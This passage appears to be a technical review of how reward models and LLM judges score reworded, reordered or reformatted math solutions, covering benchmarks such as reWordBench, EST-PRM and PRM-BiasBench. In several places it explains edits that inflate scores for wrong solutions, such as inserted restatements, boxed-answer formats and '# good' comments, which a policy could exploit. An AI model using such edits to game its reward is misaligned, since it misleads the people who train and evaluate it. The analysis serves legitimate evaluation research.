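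Editing both responses can also hide inconsistency. In the invented scores above, the reworded B still beats the reworded W, by 0.73 to 0.72, but the original B scored only 0.70 and would lose to the reworded W. This mixed comparison is more realistic, because candidates in best-of-N selection come in whatever wording the language model produced. An edit that added 0.1 to every score would not reverse any pair in which both solutions had been edited, but it would give solutions in that style a large advantage over the rest. Wu and colleagues found edits that changed raw scores drastically without reducing accuracy much, and they describe their accuracy results as a lower bound on the impact of brittleness.

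They also leave out pairs that an edit failed to change. This is sensible, because unchanged pairs would dilute any of these measures.

### The 10% threshold

Shihab and colleagues count a score as inflated if it rises by more than 10% of its original value, so a smaller rise is enough when the original score is low. A rise from 0.05 to 0.056 counts, but one from 0.85 to 0.93 does not, although it is about 13 times as large. If scores cannot exceed 1, a solution that starts above 0.91 cannot count as inflated.

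This matters for EST-PRM because about half of its solutions contain a deliberate error, and a good PRM should score those low. A high inflation rate could therefore come mostly from tiny score changes among solutions that would still lose any comparison, or from wrong solutions rising far enough to win. The second would be much more serious, but we can't tell the two cases apart from the rate alone.

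The inflation rate also leaves out score decreases, so it can be high even when a scorer's changes are symmetric around zero. For example, when Shihab and colleagues inserted restatements, Math-Shepherd's mean score fell slightly, yet 22.4% of its scores rose by more than 10%.

The formula fails for negative scores. If a solution scores −2 both before and after an edit, the threshold is 1.1 × (−2) = −2.2, so the unchanged score counts as inflated. An absolute threshold, such as a rise of 0.05, would avoid this and treat low and high scores alike, but the tester would have to choose one for each scorer's scale.

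### Correlation with correctness

When Y can only be 0 or 1, its correlation with the score has a simple form:

ρ(S, Y) = (m₁ − m₀) · √(p(1 − p)) / σ_S

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores of correct and wrong solutions, p is the share of solutions that are correct, and σ_S is the standard deviation of all the scores. An edit can lower the correlation by bringing the two means closer together or by spreading the scores out without separating the means further.

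The correlation loss misses uniform inflation, because adding a constant to every score leaves correlations unchanged. It also pools solutions to different problems, whereas best-of-N selection compares solutions to the same problem. Finally, a small loss is weak evidence of quality when the correlation was low to begin with. RLHFlow's PRM, for example, started at only 0.10 and had no meaningful loss under any of the three edits.

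The make-up of the test set also affects measures of consistency. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates a related problem with KR-20, a reliability statistic for checklists of yes-or-no items. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the judged answers varied in quality. Zhu recommends reporting that variation with any reliability figure.

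The same advice applies to ρ. Suppose a scorer has a ρ of 0.40 on a set in which half the solutions are correct. On a set in which 90% are correct, its ρ would be only about 0.25, even if it scored correct and wrong solutions exactly as before. Comparing correlation losses between benchmarks is therefore risky.

### Noise that is unrelated to correctness

Shihab and colleagues prove a result about edits that add noise to the scores. Write the edited score as S′ = S + η, so that η is the score change ΔR, and let σ_η be its standard deviation. Assume that η is uncorrelated with both correctness Y and the original score S. The covariance between score and correctness then stays the same, while the variance of the scores grows:

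Cov(S′, Y) = Cov(S, Y) + Cov(η, Y) = Cov(S, Y)

Var(S′) = σ_S² + σ_η²

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

ρ(S′, Y) = ρ(S, Y) · σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

If σ_η is half of σ_S, the multiplier is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, and a correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.36. If σ_η equals σ_S, the correlation falls to 0.28. The measure is thus fairly insensitive to noise. Changes half as large as the spread of scores would reverse many close rankings but lower the correlation by only 0.04.

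Shihab and colleagues also assume that η averages zero, but the result does not need this, because a constant shift does not change a correlation. It does need the other two assumptions, which are doubtful for scores confined to the range 0 to 1. A score near 1 has little room to rise and a score near 0 has little room to fall, so η tends to be negatively correlated with S. A reasonably good scorer gives high scores mostly to correct solutions, so η will tend to be negatively correlated with Y as well.

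Changes of similar size can have very different effects once the assumptions fail. The table starts from a correlation of 0.40 and a set in which half the solutions are correct.

| Change in the scores | σ_η | Correlation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise unrelated to S and Y | 0.5 σ_S | 0.36 |
| Every score moves halfway towards the overall mean | 0.5 σ_S | 0.40 |
| Every wrong solution rises by m₁ − m₀, and correct ones stay put | 0.4 σ_S | 0 |

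The second change shrinks all differences proportionally, so the rankings stay the same. The third change is the smallest of the three by standard deviation, but it removes the scorer's average preference for correct solutions.

Shihab and colleagues use the noise result to explain why reordering steps lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.38 to 0.23. Unrelated noise would cause a fall that large only if σ_η were about 1.3 times σ_S. Their explanation is doubtful because they also report that the scores of wrong solutions tended to rise while those of correct solutions stayed roughly the same, which means that η was correlated with Y. Any invalid reorderings left in the data would also break the assumption that the noise is unrelated to Y, because they would justifiably lower the scores of correct solutions. More likely, the correlation fell because the scores of the two groups moved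 closer together. This is worse for training than random noise, since a policy can exploit a systematic rise in the scores of wrong solutions.

### Judges that answer differently on each run

A reward model that computes its score in a single pass gives practically the same score every time it reads the same text. But a judge's mark can change between runs on identical text, so comparing one mark for A with one for A1 cannot separate the effect of the wording from this variation.

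Repeating the test on unchanged text separates the two sources. Suppose that a judge's mark is the solution's typical mark plus an effect of the wording, with variance σ_w², and an independent effect of the run, with variance σ_e². Then:

variance across rewordings, each marked once = σ_w² + σ_e²

variance across exact repeats = σ_e²

Subtracting the variance across repeats from the variance across versions gives an estimate of σ_w². Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* to study travel plans for groups. They wrote 55 versions of each of 60 plans, preserving the itinerary and how well it met each traveller's needs, and had three judges score every version once and the original five times. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight travellers, the variance was 1.10 across versions and 0.42 across repeats, so about 0.68 is attributable to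 presentation.

The reported ratio of the variance across versions to the variance across repeats is about 2.6 in this case. A judge that ignored presentation entirely would have a ratio of about 1, because the marks for different versions also contain run-to-run noise. The ratio is undefined for Gemini-3-Flash, whose repeat variance was zero. The difference between the two variances can also be unreliable, because five repeats give only a rough estimate of the repeat variance. For some of the low-quality plans, one judge's variance was higher across repeats than across versions, which would imply a negative σ_w².

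All of these runs used temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. Two of the three judges still varied between repeats, so a tester cannot assume that this setting removes all the noise, though it does remove much of it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, came from using a temperature of 0.7.

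Averaging k runs per version reduces the run-to-run variance to σ_e²/k but does not change σ_w². It also doesn't improve accuracy if the judge's typical mark is wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave identical marks on 97.3% of responses across three runs, but its marks for mathematics correlated at only 0.026 with human ratings.

Verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect" require a slightly different calculation, because they have no natural variance scale. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) run a judge four times on each item, twice with each of two wordings of its instructions. They then subtract the rate at which its verdicts match under identical wording from the rate at which they match across wordings. The same four calls would work for a pair of equivalent solutions, with the solution varied instead of the instructions.

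The subtraction can make a noisy judge look stable. If a judge passes A with probability q and A1 with probability q′, the expected gap between its two agreement rates is (q − q′)². A judge that always passes A and always fails A1 has a gap of 1, while one that passes A in 60% of runs and A1 in 40% has a gap of 0.04, even though its majority verdict also reverses. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about wording when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They saw this problem when they ran a judge inside an agent program instead of calling it directly. Its agreement with itself fell more than its agreement across wordings, so the estimated effect of wording shrank.

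### When every rewording has to pass

Some tests reword each item several times and count the item as consistent only if the model handles every rewording correctly. If a model handles each of k rewordings correctly with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, it handles all of them correctly with probability p^k. When p is 95%, this is about 86% for three rewordings, 74% for six and 60% for ten, so the same model can get very different consistency rates on benchmarks that use different numbers of rewordings.

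*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) examined this problem in models that answer questions rather than score solutions. It asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, using 50 theorems and about six rewordings of each. The models differed much more in the share of theorems for which they got every version right (from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o) than in their accuracy on single items (86% to 96.4%).

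A permutation test measured how much of the gap between models came from compounding alone. It shuffled each model's right and wrong answers at random across all items, 10,000 times, which preserves the model's accuracy but breaks any link between versions of the same theorem. The range between models was about 40 points in the shuffled data and 32 points in the real data, so compounding alone could account for the whole gap.

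The observed rates were also about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones on average. Wrong answers clustered on particular theorems, as they would if some theorems were harder. This clustering counts in favour of consistency, because a model that treated all versions of a theorem alike would get either all or none of them right, and its all-correct rate would equal its accuracy. With 95% accuracy and six rewordings, the all-correct rate would be 74% if errors were independent and 95% if the model were perfectly consistent. A rate of 80% would therefore be fairly close to what independent errors produce, though it might look high by itself.

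Thomas and Thomas propose another measure, the conditional inconsistency rate. Of the theorems a model gets right in their original wording, this is the share it gets wrong in at least one rewording. On the 43 theorems that every model got right originally, the rate was 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This comparison is fairer because every model has shown that it can answer the original questions.

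They argue that this condition solves the compounding problem, but it solves only part of it. Errors still compound because a failure on any one of six rewordings counts. If the errors were independent, failure rates of about 1% and 9% per rewording would produce the two figures. The difference between the models is still large, but it would be misleading to conclude that Claude Haiku 4.5 gets two in five rewordings wrong.

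They also checked whether the wrong answers were due to chance by sampling eight answers to each item at temperature 0.7. They called a failure systematic if the model was right in at most a quarter of the samples. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on at least one rewording of 37.5% of the theorems it knew, and it failed systematically on 35.4%. Randomness in sampling therefore explains very little of its inconsistency.

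Like errors, invalid rewordings are more likely to appear in larger sets. If 3% of rewordings change the meaning, about 17% of sets of six contain at least one that does, and a model that answers the changed problem correctly will look inconsistent. Thomas and Thomas flag a rewording as suspect when at least six of the nine models fail it after passing the original. They applied a similar rule with four models to MathCheck, a published benchmark, and flagged 4 of its 129 rewordings. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The rule would be riskier in a test of reward models. If most of them shared a bias, such as one against terse solutions, the rule would flag valid terse rewordings as faulty and remove the evidence of the bias.

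## Reward models that give one score to a whole solution

Most of the evidence on how outcome reward models respond to edited text comes from reWordBench, and only a small part of it concerns mathematics. Wu and colleagues chose ten models from the top of the RewardBench ranking on 2 December 2024, keeping only the newest version from each family. Seven of them give each response a score. One of these has 3 billion parameters, four have 8 billion, and the other two have 20 and 27 billion. The remaining three, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, are language models that pick one of two responses. In the published version, Wu and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to pick between responses. All of these models rate chat and code as well as mathematics.

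### Which of the 28 edits apply to mathematics

| Group | Edits | Applied to mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed templates (5) | Quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a Twitter handle, a web address, "and true is true" | Yes |
| Changes to the prompt only (4) | The preferred response pasted above or below the prompt; the prompt in the Rot-13 or Rot-2 cipher | Yes |
| Noise (10) | Paraphrase, back-translation, conversion to speech and back, look-alike characters, five kinds of typing error, one deleted word | No |
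| Code (4) | Compressed programs, two kinds of added comment, appended code | No |
| Answer format (1) | Boxed answer exchanged for an "# Answer" heading, and the reverse | Only mathematics |
| Safety (4) | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | No |

Ten edits apply to mathematics, and four of them change only the problem. The other six change the solution, but none rewords it. Five of these six are fixed templates, and their results combine mathematics with chat and safety. Only the sixth, which swaps the answer format, has a result for mathematics alone.

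Results for the Reasoning category, which includes code, are a poor substitute because some of the code edits are much more adversarial. One edit adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. This cut the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 93% to 22%.

On the pooled data, most templates did little harm. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points across the ten models. Appending phrases like "and true is true" lowered it by 0.4 to 7.0 points in nine models, but raised it from 70.6% to 83.5% in QRM-Llama3.1-8B. At least one in eight of that model's preferences must have reversed, so it was inconsistent even though the edit made it more accurate.

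Changing the prompt lowered accuracy more. With the preferred response pasted above the prompt, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell from 87.0% to 44.1%, which is below chance. The results from the two ciphers are less clear evidence about the effect of unfamiliar text. Accuracy fell more under Rot-2, the rarer cipher, than under Rot-13 in nine of the ten models, but the difference was usually only a few points. The Rot-2 prompt, as Wu and colleagues print it, also wrongly describes the cipher as a shift of 13 letters, which could explain some of the extra loss.

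On chat and safety data, paraphrasing lowered InternLM2-20B-Reward from 88% to 80% and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 91% to 75%. Random letter substitutions in 30% of words lowered the Skywork model by only about 5 points. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, though, and the same drops may not occur in mathematics.

### Swapping the answer formats

RewardBench's preferred solutions mark the answer with a box, while its rejected ones use a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy for nine of ten models, and the average drop across all ten was about 10 points.

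| Model | Original formats | Swapped formats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93% | 80% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 91% | 86% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98% | 91% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 53% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 80% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 97% | 83% |
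| Self-taught-evaluator-Llama-3.1-70B | 84% | 79% |

A scorer that looked only at the format would have fallen from 100% to 0%, and none of these models came close. To interpret the smaller drops, suppose the preferred solution leads the rejected one by d before format is counted, and a box earns a bonus of b over a heading. The ranking is then correct if d + b > 0 with the original formats, and if d − b > 0 with the formats swapped. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the bonus was large enough to decide about 22% of the pairs. If both solutions had the same format, only d would matter, and accuracy would be between 73% and 95%. The original benchmark therefore probably overstates how well this model judges mathematics, but the swapped version understates it.

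In best-of-N selection, the bonus matters only when some candidates box their answers and others don't.

InternLM2-20B-Reward shows that a reward model can be accurate without depending on the format. The accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B also barely changed, but it was close to chance from the start and so had little room to fall. Large models can still depend on the format, since the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell by about 20 points.

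The test can't distinguish a bonus for boxes from a penalty for headings, though a version with boxes in both solutions would have helped. Other differences in style also remain after the swap. In the pair that Wu and colleagues print, the preferred solution sets out its calculation in aligned equations, and the rejected one is a sentence that begins "I know that". If many pairs differ in this way, even the accuracy after the swap may partly reflect style.

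The swap also changed the models' ranking. Before it, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B led the seven models that score responses separately. After it, InternLM2-20B-Reward overtook URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B dropped from second place to fifth. The model that was most accurate on the original data lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

After the swap, Wu and colleagues also saw large drops in the raw scores of preferred solutions and increases in those of rejected ones. They warn that such changes may destabilize reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

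### How a scorer learns to reward format

Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The usual method, based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, maximizes

log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one and σ is the sigmoid function. Nothing in this objective specifies why one response is better. Any feature that is more common among preferred responses helps to satisfy it.

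Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, one for the mathematics and one for the format. Training raises the format weight on each pair where only the preferred response has a box, and lowers it where only the rejected response has one. If there are 60 pairs of the first kind and 40 of the second, the weight starts to grow.

A strong format cue can also slow the learning of mathematics. The size of the training step for each pair of solutions is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between their scores. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, but only 0.05 once the format alone creates a gap of 3. The model then learns about a tenth as much mathematics from the pair as it did at first.

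A solution's length and source can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues note that preference data may favour longer responses. They also note that human judgements are expensive, so training sets are usually small, which makes overfitting more likely. If a strong language model wrote most of the preferred solutions and a weak one wrote most of the rejected ones, the strong model's phrasing would also predict the label.

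Labels from an answer checker don't fully remove the problem. A solution that hits the length limit before reaching its answer has no box, so the checker marks it wrong. An outcome reward model trained on these labels could therefore learn to treat a box as evidence of correctness. Boxed answers are also common in competition mathematics datasets, so the models in reWordBench could have learned to favour them without being trained on RewardBench.

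### Explicit and implicit reward models

The way a model computes its score also affects how it treats rewordings. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and objective, and compared them.

An explicit reward model converts the problem and solution into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, h(x, y). The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with learned weights u:

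r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

An implicit reward model derives its score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the solution's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score compares the trained model π with a reference model π_ref, where β is a positive constant:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Suppose that a training step teaches an explicit model to rank Solution A above W. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the score of the reworded A1 changes by

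Δr(A1) = c · ⟨h(A1), h(A) − h(W)⟩

where c is positive. A1's wording matters only through its representation. If that is more closely aligned with A's than with W's, A1's score rises along with A's. This is plausible but not guaranteed in mathematics, because W shares more words with A than A1 does.

In an implicit model, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making one wording more likely makes others less likely. Take an invented case in which the preferred solution starts with "Pair" and the rejected one with "Add", while their paraphrases start with "Match" and "Sum". Treat each word as one token. For the first word v, the general formula of Razin and colleagues reduces to

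Δr(v) ∝ 1[v = Pair] − 1[v = Add] − (p(Pair) − p(Add))

where p is the probability before the training step.

| First word | Probability before | Relative change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair (preferred) | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Match (paraphrase of preferred) | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Add (rejected) | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Sum (paraphrase of rejected) | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Training raises the score of the preferred wording but lowers the score of its paraphrase. The scores of the two paraphrases fall by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about which of them is better. Razin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for single-token responses. An implicit reward model's accuracy stays at 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, however long training lasts.

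For longer solutions, the formula sums terms for every pair of positions in the two texts. A term's coefficient is positive if the tokens at the two positions are the same and can be negative if they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

A test by Razin and colleagues counts against another possible explanation for the weakness of implicit models, that they have to learn to write correct solutions as well as recognize them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Implicit models ranked a valid route above an invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs but never produced a valid route themselves, so they evidently did not need to write solutions in order to recognize them.

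### Results on paraphrases, translations and mathematics

In a small controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to rank agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four handwritten responses of each type. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. When tested on new statements with paraphrased responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 1.9% of the time.

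This is much worse than guessing, probably in part because of the choice of paraphrases. Both agreeing paraphrases start with "My response would be", but the only training responses that started with "My" expressed disagreement, so an implicit model would have learned to score that opening lower. The scores still depend on wording, but other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the chat tests, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the test responses. They also trained models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. The last column below is for a third kind of model, whose score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked if the response is correct.

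| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | "Yes" probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Original responses | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
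| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |

The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on paraphrased chat in all 18 comparisons. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both kinds, 6.5 and 6.7 points, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. These results are good evidence that explicit models are more accurate on reworded chat, but weak evidence that rewording lowers their accuracy less.

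In the last row, the implicit models trained on RewardMATH fall to chance on RewardBench. Razin and colleagues treat RewardBench as a change of wording, but the two sets contain different solutions, so this does not test how a model scores two versions of the same one. RewardBench also has the boxed-answer artefact. The explicit models did slightly better there than on held-out examples from their own training set, which might mean that the format helped them. Repeating the test with the formats swapped would be an easy way to find out.

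Implicit models sometimes do better than explicit ones at mathematics. After training on chat, the implicit models scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics, while the explicit models were near chance. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons for such reversals to future work.

### Newer tests

Few published studies test newer outcome reward models on reworded mathematics. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematics and lists an outcome reward model among its four scorers. But it deletes or alters parts of the input instead of rewording solutions, and its main comparisons use a PRM from Skywork. Selecting from 16 candidates per problem, this PRM picked a right answer on 85.4% of MATH-500 when its input included the problem and 86.0% when it did not. Much of the information the PRM needs is evidently in the solution's text, perhaps because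 solutions usually repeat the important parts of the problem.

Other recent tests of rewording are outside mathematics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models for robots by keeping the robot's recorded movements fixed and rewording the goal. It counts how often one wording gets a score that indicates failure while another gets a score that indicates success. This measure would also suit mathematical solutions, since it does not require treating any version as the original.

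Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for inconsistencies instead of choosing edits in advance. They use the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards responses that should count as equally good or bad but score differently. Their data cover chat and safety. Wu and colleagues expect edits targeted at a particular model to do more damage than their own, which were not designed for any one model. In mathematics, the results of this kind of search would need careful checking, because looking for correct solutions with low scores would also tend to turn up solutions that the language model had made incorrect.

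## Process reward models under rewording and rearrangement

Two tests published in 2026 seem to conflict on how editing a mathematical solution affects the score a PRM gives it. Tiwari and colleagues, who built PRM-BiasBench, found that rewording a solution barely changed its score. Shihab and colleagues, who built EST-PRM, found that inserting restatements raised nearly half of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores by more than 10%. Both groups tested this PRM, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict.

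### The two sets of results

Tiwari and colleagues tested the Qwen model and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. The table gives the mean score change for each edit that should preserve the reasoning, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Longer wording | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
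| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |

Longer and shorter wording both lowered the scores slightly, so these results show no sign of a bias towards length. *CoLD*, however, reports that a PRM consistently scored steps higher after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them to be wordier. Its evidence is a plot of step scores without an effect size, so it is hard to tell how serious the conflict is.

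The spread matters more than the mean for best-of-N selection. Skywork's standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07 are large enough to reorder solutions with similar scores fairly often. Qwen's scores vary less, except when a step gives its conclusion before its reason.

Shihab and colleagues tested five PRMs and, as a control, a Llama-3-8B judge that marks each solution 1 or 0. Each cell below shows the drop in correlation with correctness, then the share of scores that rose by more than 10%.

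| Scorer | Correlation before | Restatements | Reordered steps | Confidence words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |
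| Llama-3-8B judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

If half the solutions are correct, and the scores of correct and wrong solutions are normally distributed with the same spread, Math-Shepherd's original correlation means that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one about 72% of the time. After reordering, the correlation falls to 0.229, which corresponds to about 63% under the same assumptions.

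Restatement was the most damaging edit for Qwen and DeepSeek, and reordering was the most damaging for Skywork. For Math-Shepherd, the 95% intervals of the two losses overlap, so it is unclear which edit was worse. The two studies may have tested different Skywork models, since Shihab and colleagues list theirs as having 8 billion parameters, while other papers report tests of versions with 1.5 and 7 billion.

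### How much the studies really disagree

The two studies share almost no edits. No edit in PRM-BiasBench adds or moves a step. The edit in EST-PRM closest to plain rewording adds words such as "clearly", and it lowered each PRM's correlation by at most 0.02. The two studies therefore found fairly similar results for similar edits.

The measures also differ. Shihab and colleagues report mean score changes only for Math-Shepherd: −0.027 for restatements, +0.021 for reordering and −0.003 for confidence words. None is larger than the changes in PRM-BiasBench. Small changes can still cause a large share of scores to rise by more than 10%. If score changes were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, which is Qwen's value for reordering within a step, about 27% of solutions that start at 0.5 would gain more than 10%. Qwen's 21.5% under reordered steps is therefore compatible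 with the instability that Tiwari and colleagues found.

The 47.6% for restatements is harder to explain this way. If rises and falls were equally common, nearly every rise would have to exceed 10%. The restatements more likely raised Qwen's scores systematically.

Such a rise would have been difficult to see in PRM-BiasBench. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a problem, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so the unedited solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the rewording results come from similar solutions, few of their scores could have risen much, whatever the PRM's biases. About half of the solutions in EST-PRM contain a deliberate error, so their scores should have had plenty of room to rise.

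### Restatements under different scoring rules

Shihab and colleagues score a solution by the mean of its step scores. Take a solution with k steps and mean step score r̄, and insert m restatements with mean score r_ins. If the original steps keep their scores, the new solution score is

S′ = (k·r̄ + m·r_ins) / (k + m)

Subtracting the original score r̄ gives the score change:

ΔR = (m / (k + m)) · (r_ins − r̄)

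Adding restatements to a solution raises its score whenever they score higher than the solution's original average. This can happen even if the PRM scores every step sensibly, because a true restatement of an earlier result is a correct step.

In the running example, W's invented step scores were 0.20, 0.95 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.70. Adding two restatements that score 0.90 each raises this mean by 2/5 × 0.20 = 0.08. Solution A's mean is 0.95, so adding the same two restatements lowers it by 2/5 × 0.05 = 0.02. The gap between the correct and the wrong solution shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15.

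| Rule | A | W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.70 → 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Product | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| Last step | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.95 |

When a solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, an extra step can lower the score but never raise it. A restatement in the middle has no effect when only the last step's score is used.

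The calculation assumes that the original steps keep their scores, but a PRM scores each step in the context of the steps before it, so a restatement can change the scores of later steps. This adds a second term to ΔR, equal to k/(k + m) times the change in the original steps' mean score. Changes to later steps' scores are also the only way a restatement in the middle could raise a minimum, product or last-step score.

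Qwen's 47.6% therefore comes from averaging its step scores, a rule that suits it badly. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the model, multiply the step scores, and Tiwari and colleagues take the minimum. The mean is a particularly poor choice because Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first wrong one from the training data, so the model was never trained to score the rest of a solution that has already gone wrong. The mean gives those steps full weight. In EST-PRM's wrong solutions the error sits near the middle, so the steps after it make up roughly half of the solution.

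The mean also dilutes the effect of a single wrong step, which may partly explain why the correlations in EST-PRM are low even before any edit.

Two other results fit the formula. Restatements make up a larger share of a short solution, so they should do more harm there. Qwen's loss was 0.108 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems with short solutions, compared with 0.089 overall. The formula also requires restatements to score about as well as ordinary correct steps, and *PRMBench* suggests that they do. At spotting redundant steps, Qwen scored 49.0, Skywork 56.4 and Math-Shepherd 44.0, while random guessing scores about 50 and people scored 80.2.

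The correlation falls because solutions differ in length and in how well their restatements score. If k, m and r_ins were the same for every solution, the formula would only rescale the scores, so the gap between A and W would shrink without changing the correlation. Restatements also tend to raise low scores and lower high ones, which would explain how 22.4% of Math-Shepherd's scores rose by more than 10% while its mean score fell.

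The obvious next experiment is to recompute EST-PRM's results with each solution scored by the minimum, the product or the last of its step scores. This needs no new model runs, because Shihab and colleagues already had to collect the step scores. I suspect most of Qwen's inflation would disappear.

### Reordered steps

A mean does not depend on the order of its terms, so the effect of reordering needs another explanation. Some PRMs may estimate the chance of eventual success instead of judging the current step. Math-Shepherd's training labels came from completions, and Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's score as an estimate of success. These two PRMs lost the most correlation under reordering.

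The mean score would depend on the order of the steps even if each score were a perfect estimate of the chance of success. Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong in the second step, and the third step is correct and doesn't use the second. Success is likely after the first step and unlikely from the error onwards, so the scores might be 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.375. Swapping the second and third steps delays the error and gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.55. The last score is 0.2 in both versions. In a correct solution, success stays likely throughout, so the order affects the mean much less.

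This account predicts a higher mean only when the error moves later, and Shihab and colleagues don't report how often that happened. *PRMBench* also found that Math-Shepherd detects errors better the later they occur, which would lower the mean in those cases.

Wrong solutions drift upwards in the plot of Math-Shepherd's scores, which could account for much of the drop in correlation. Shihab and colleagues read the same plot as evidence of noise unrelated to correctness. Scores rose by 0.021 on average, so if half the solutions are wrong and only their scores changed, those scores rose by about 0.042. The effect on the correlation depends on the spread of the scores, which the paper doesn't give. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the drift alone would lower the correlation from 0.38 to about 0.28. With a standard deviation of 0.14, it would lower it to 0.23, which is the entire observed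 drop.

### Edits that should lower the score

The table gives the mean changes for PRM-BiasBench's four damaging edits, again with standard deviations in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers in the problem changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unjustified assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Problem swapped for another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
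| Problem removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Qwen distinguishes rewording from errors fairly well. Its score hardly changes when a solution is reworded but drops sharply when the numbers no longer match. Skywork distinguishes them much less clearly. An unjustified assumption lowers its score by 0.15 on average, only about four times as much as shorter wording does.

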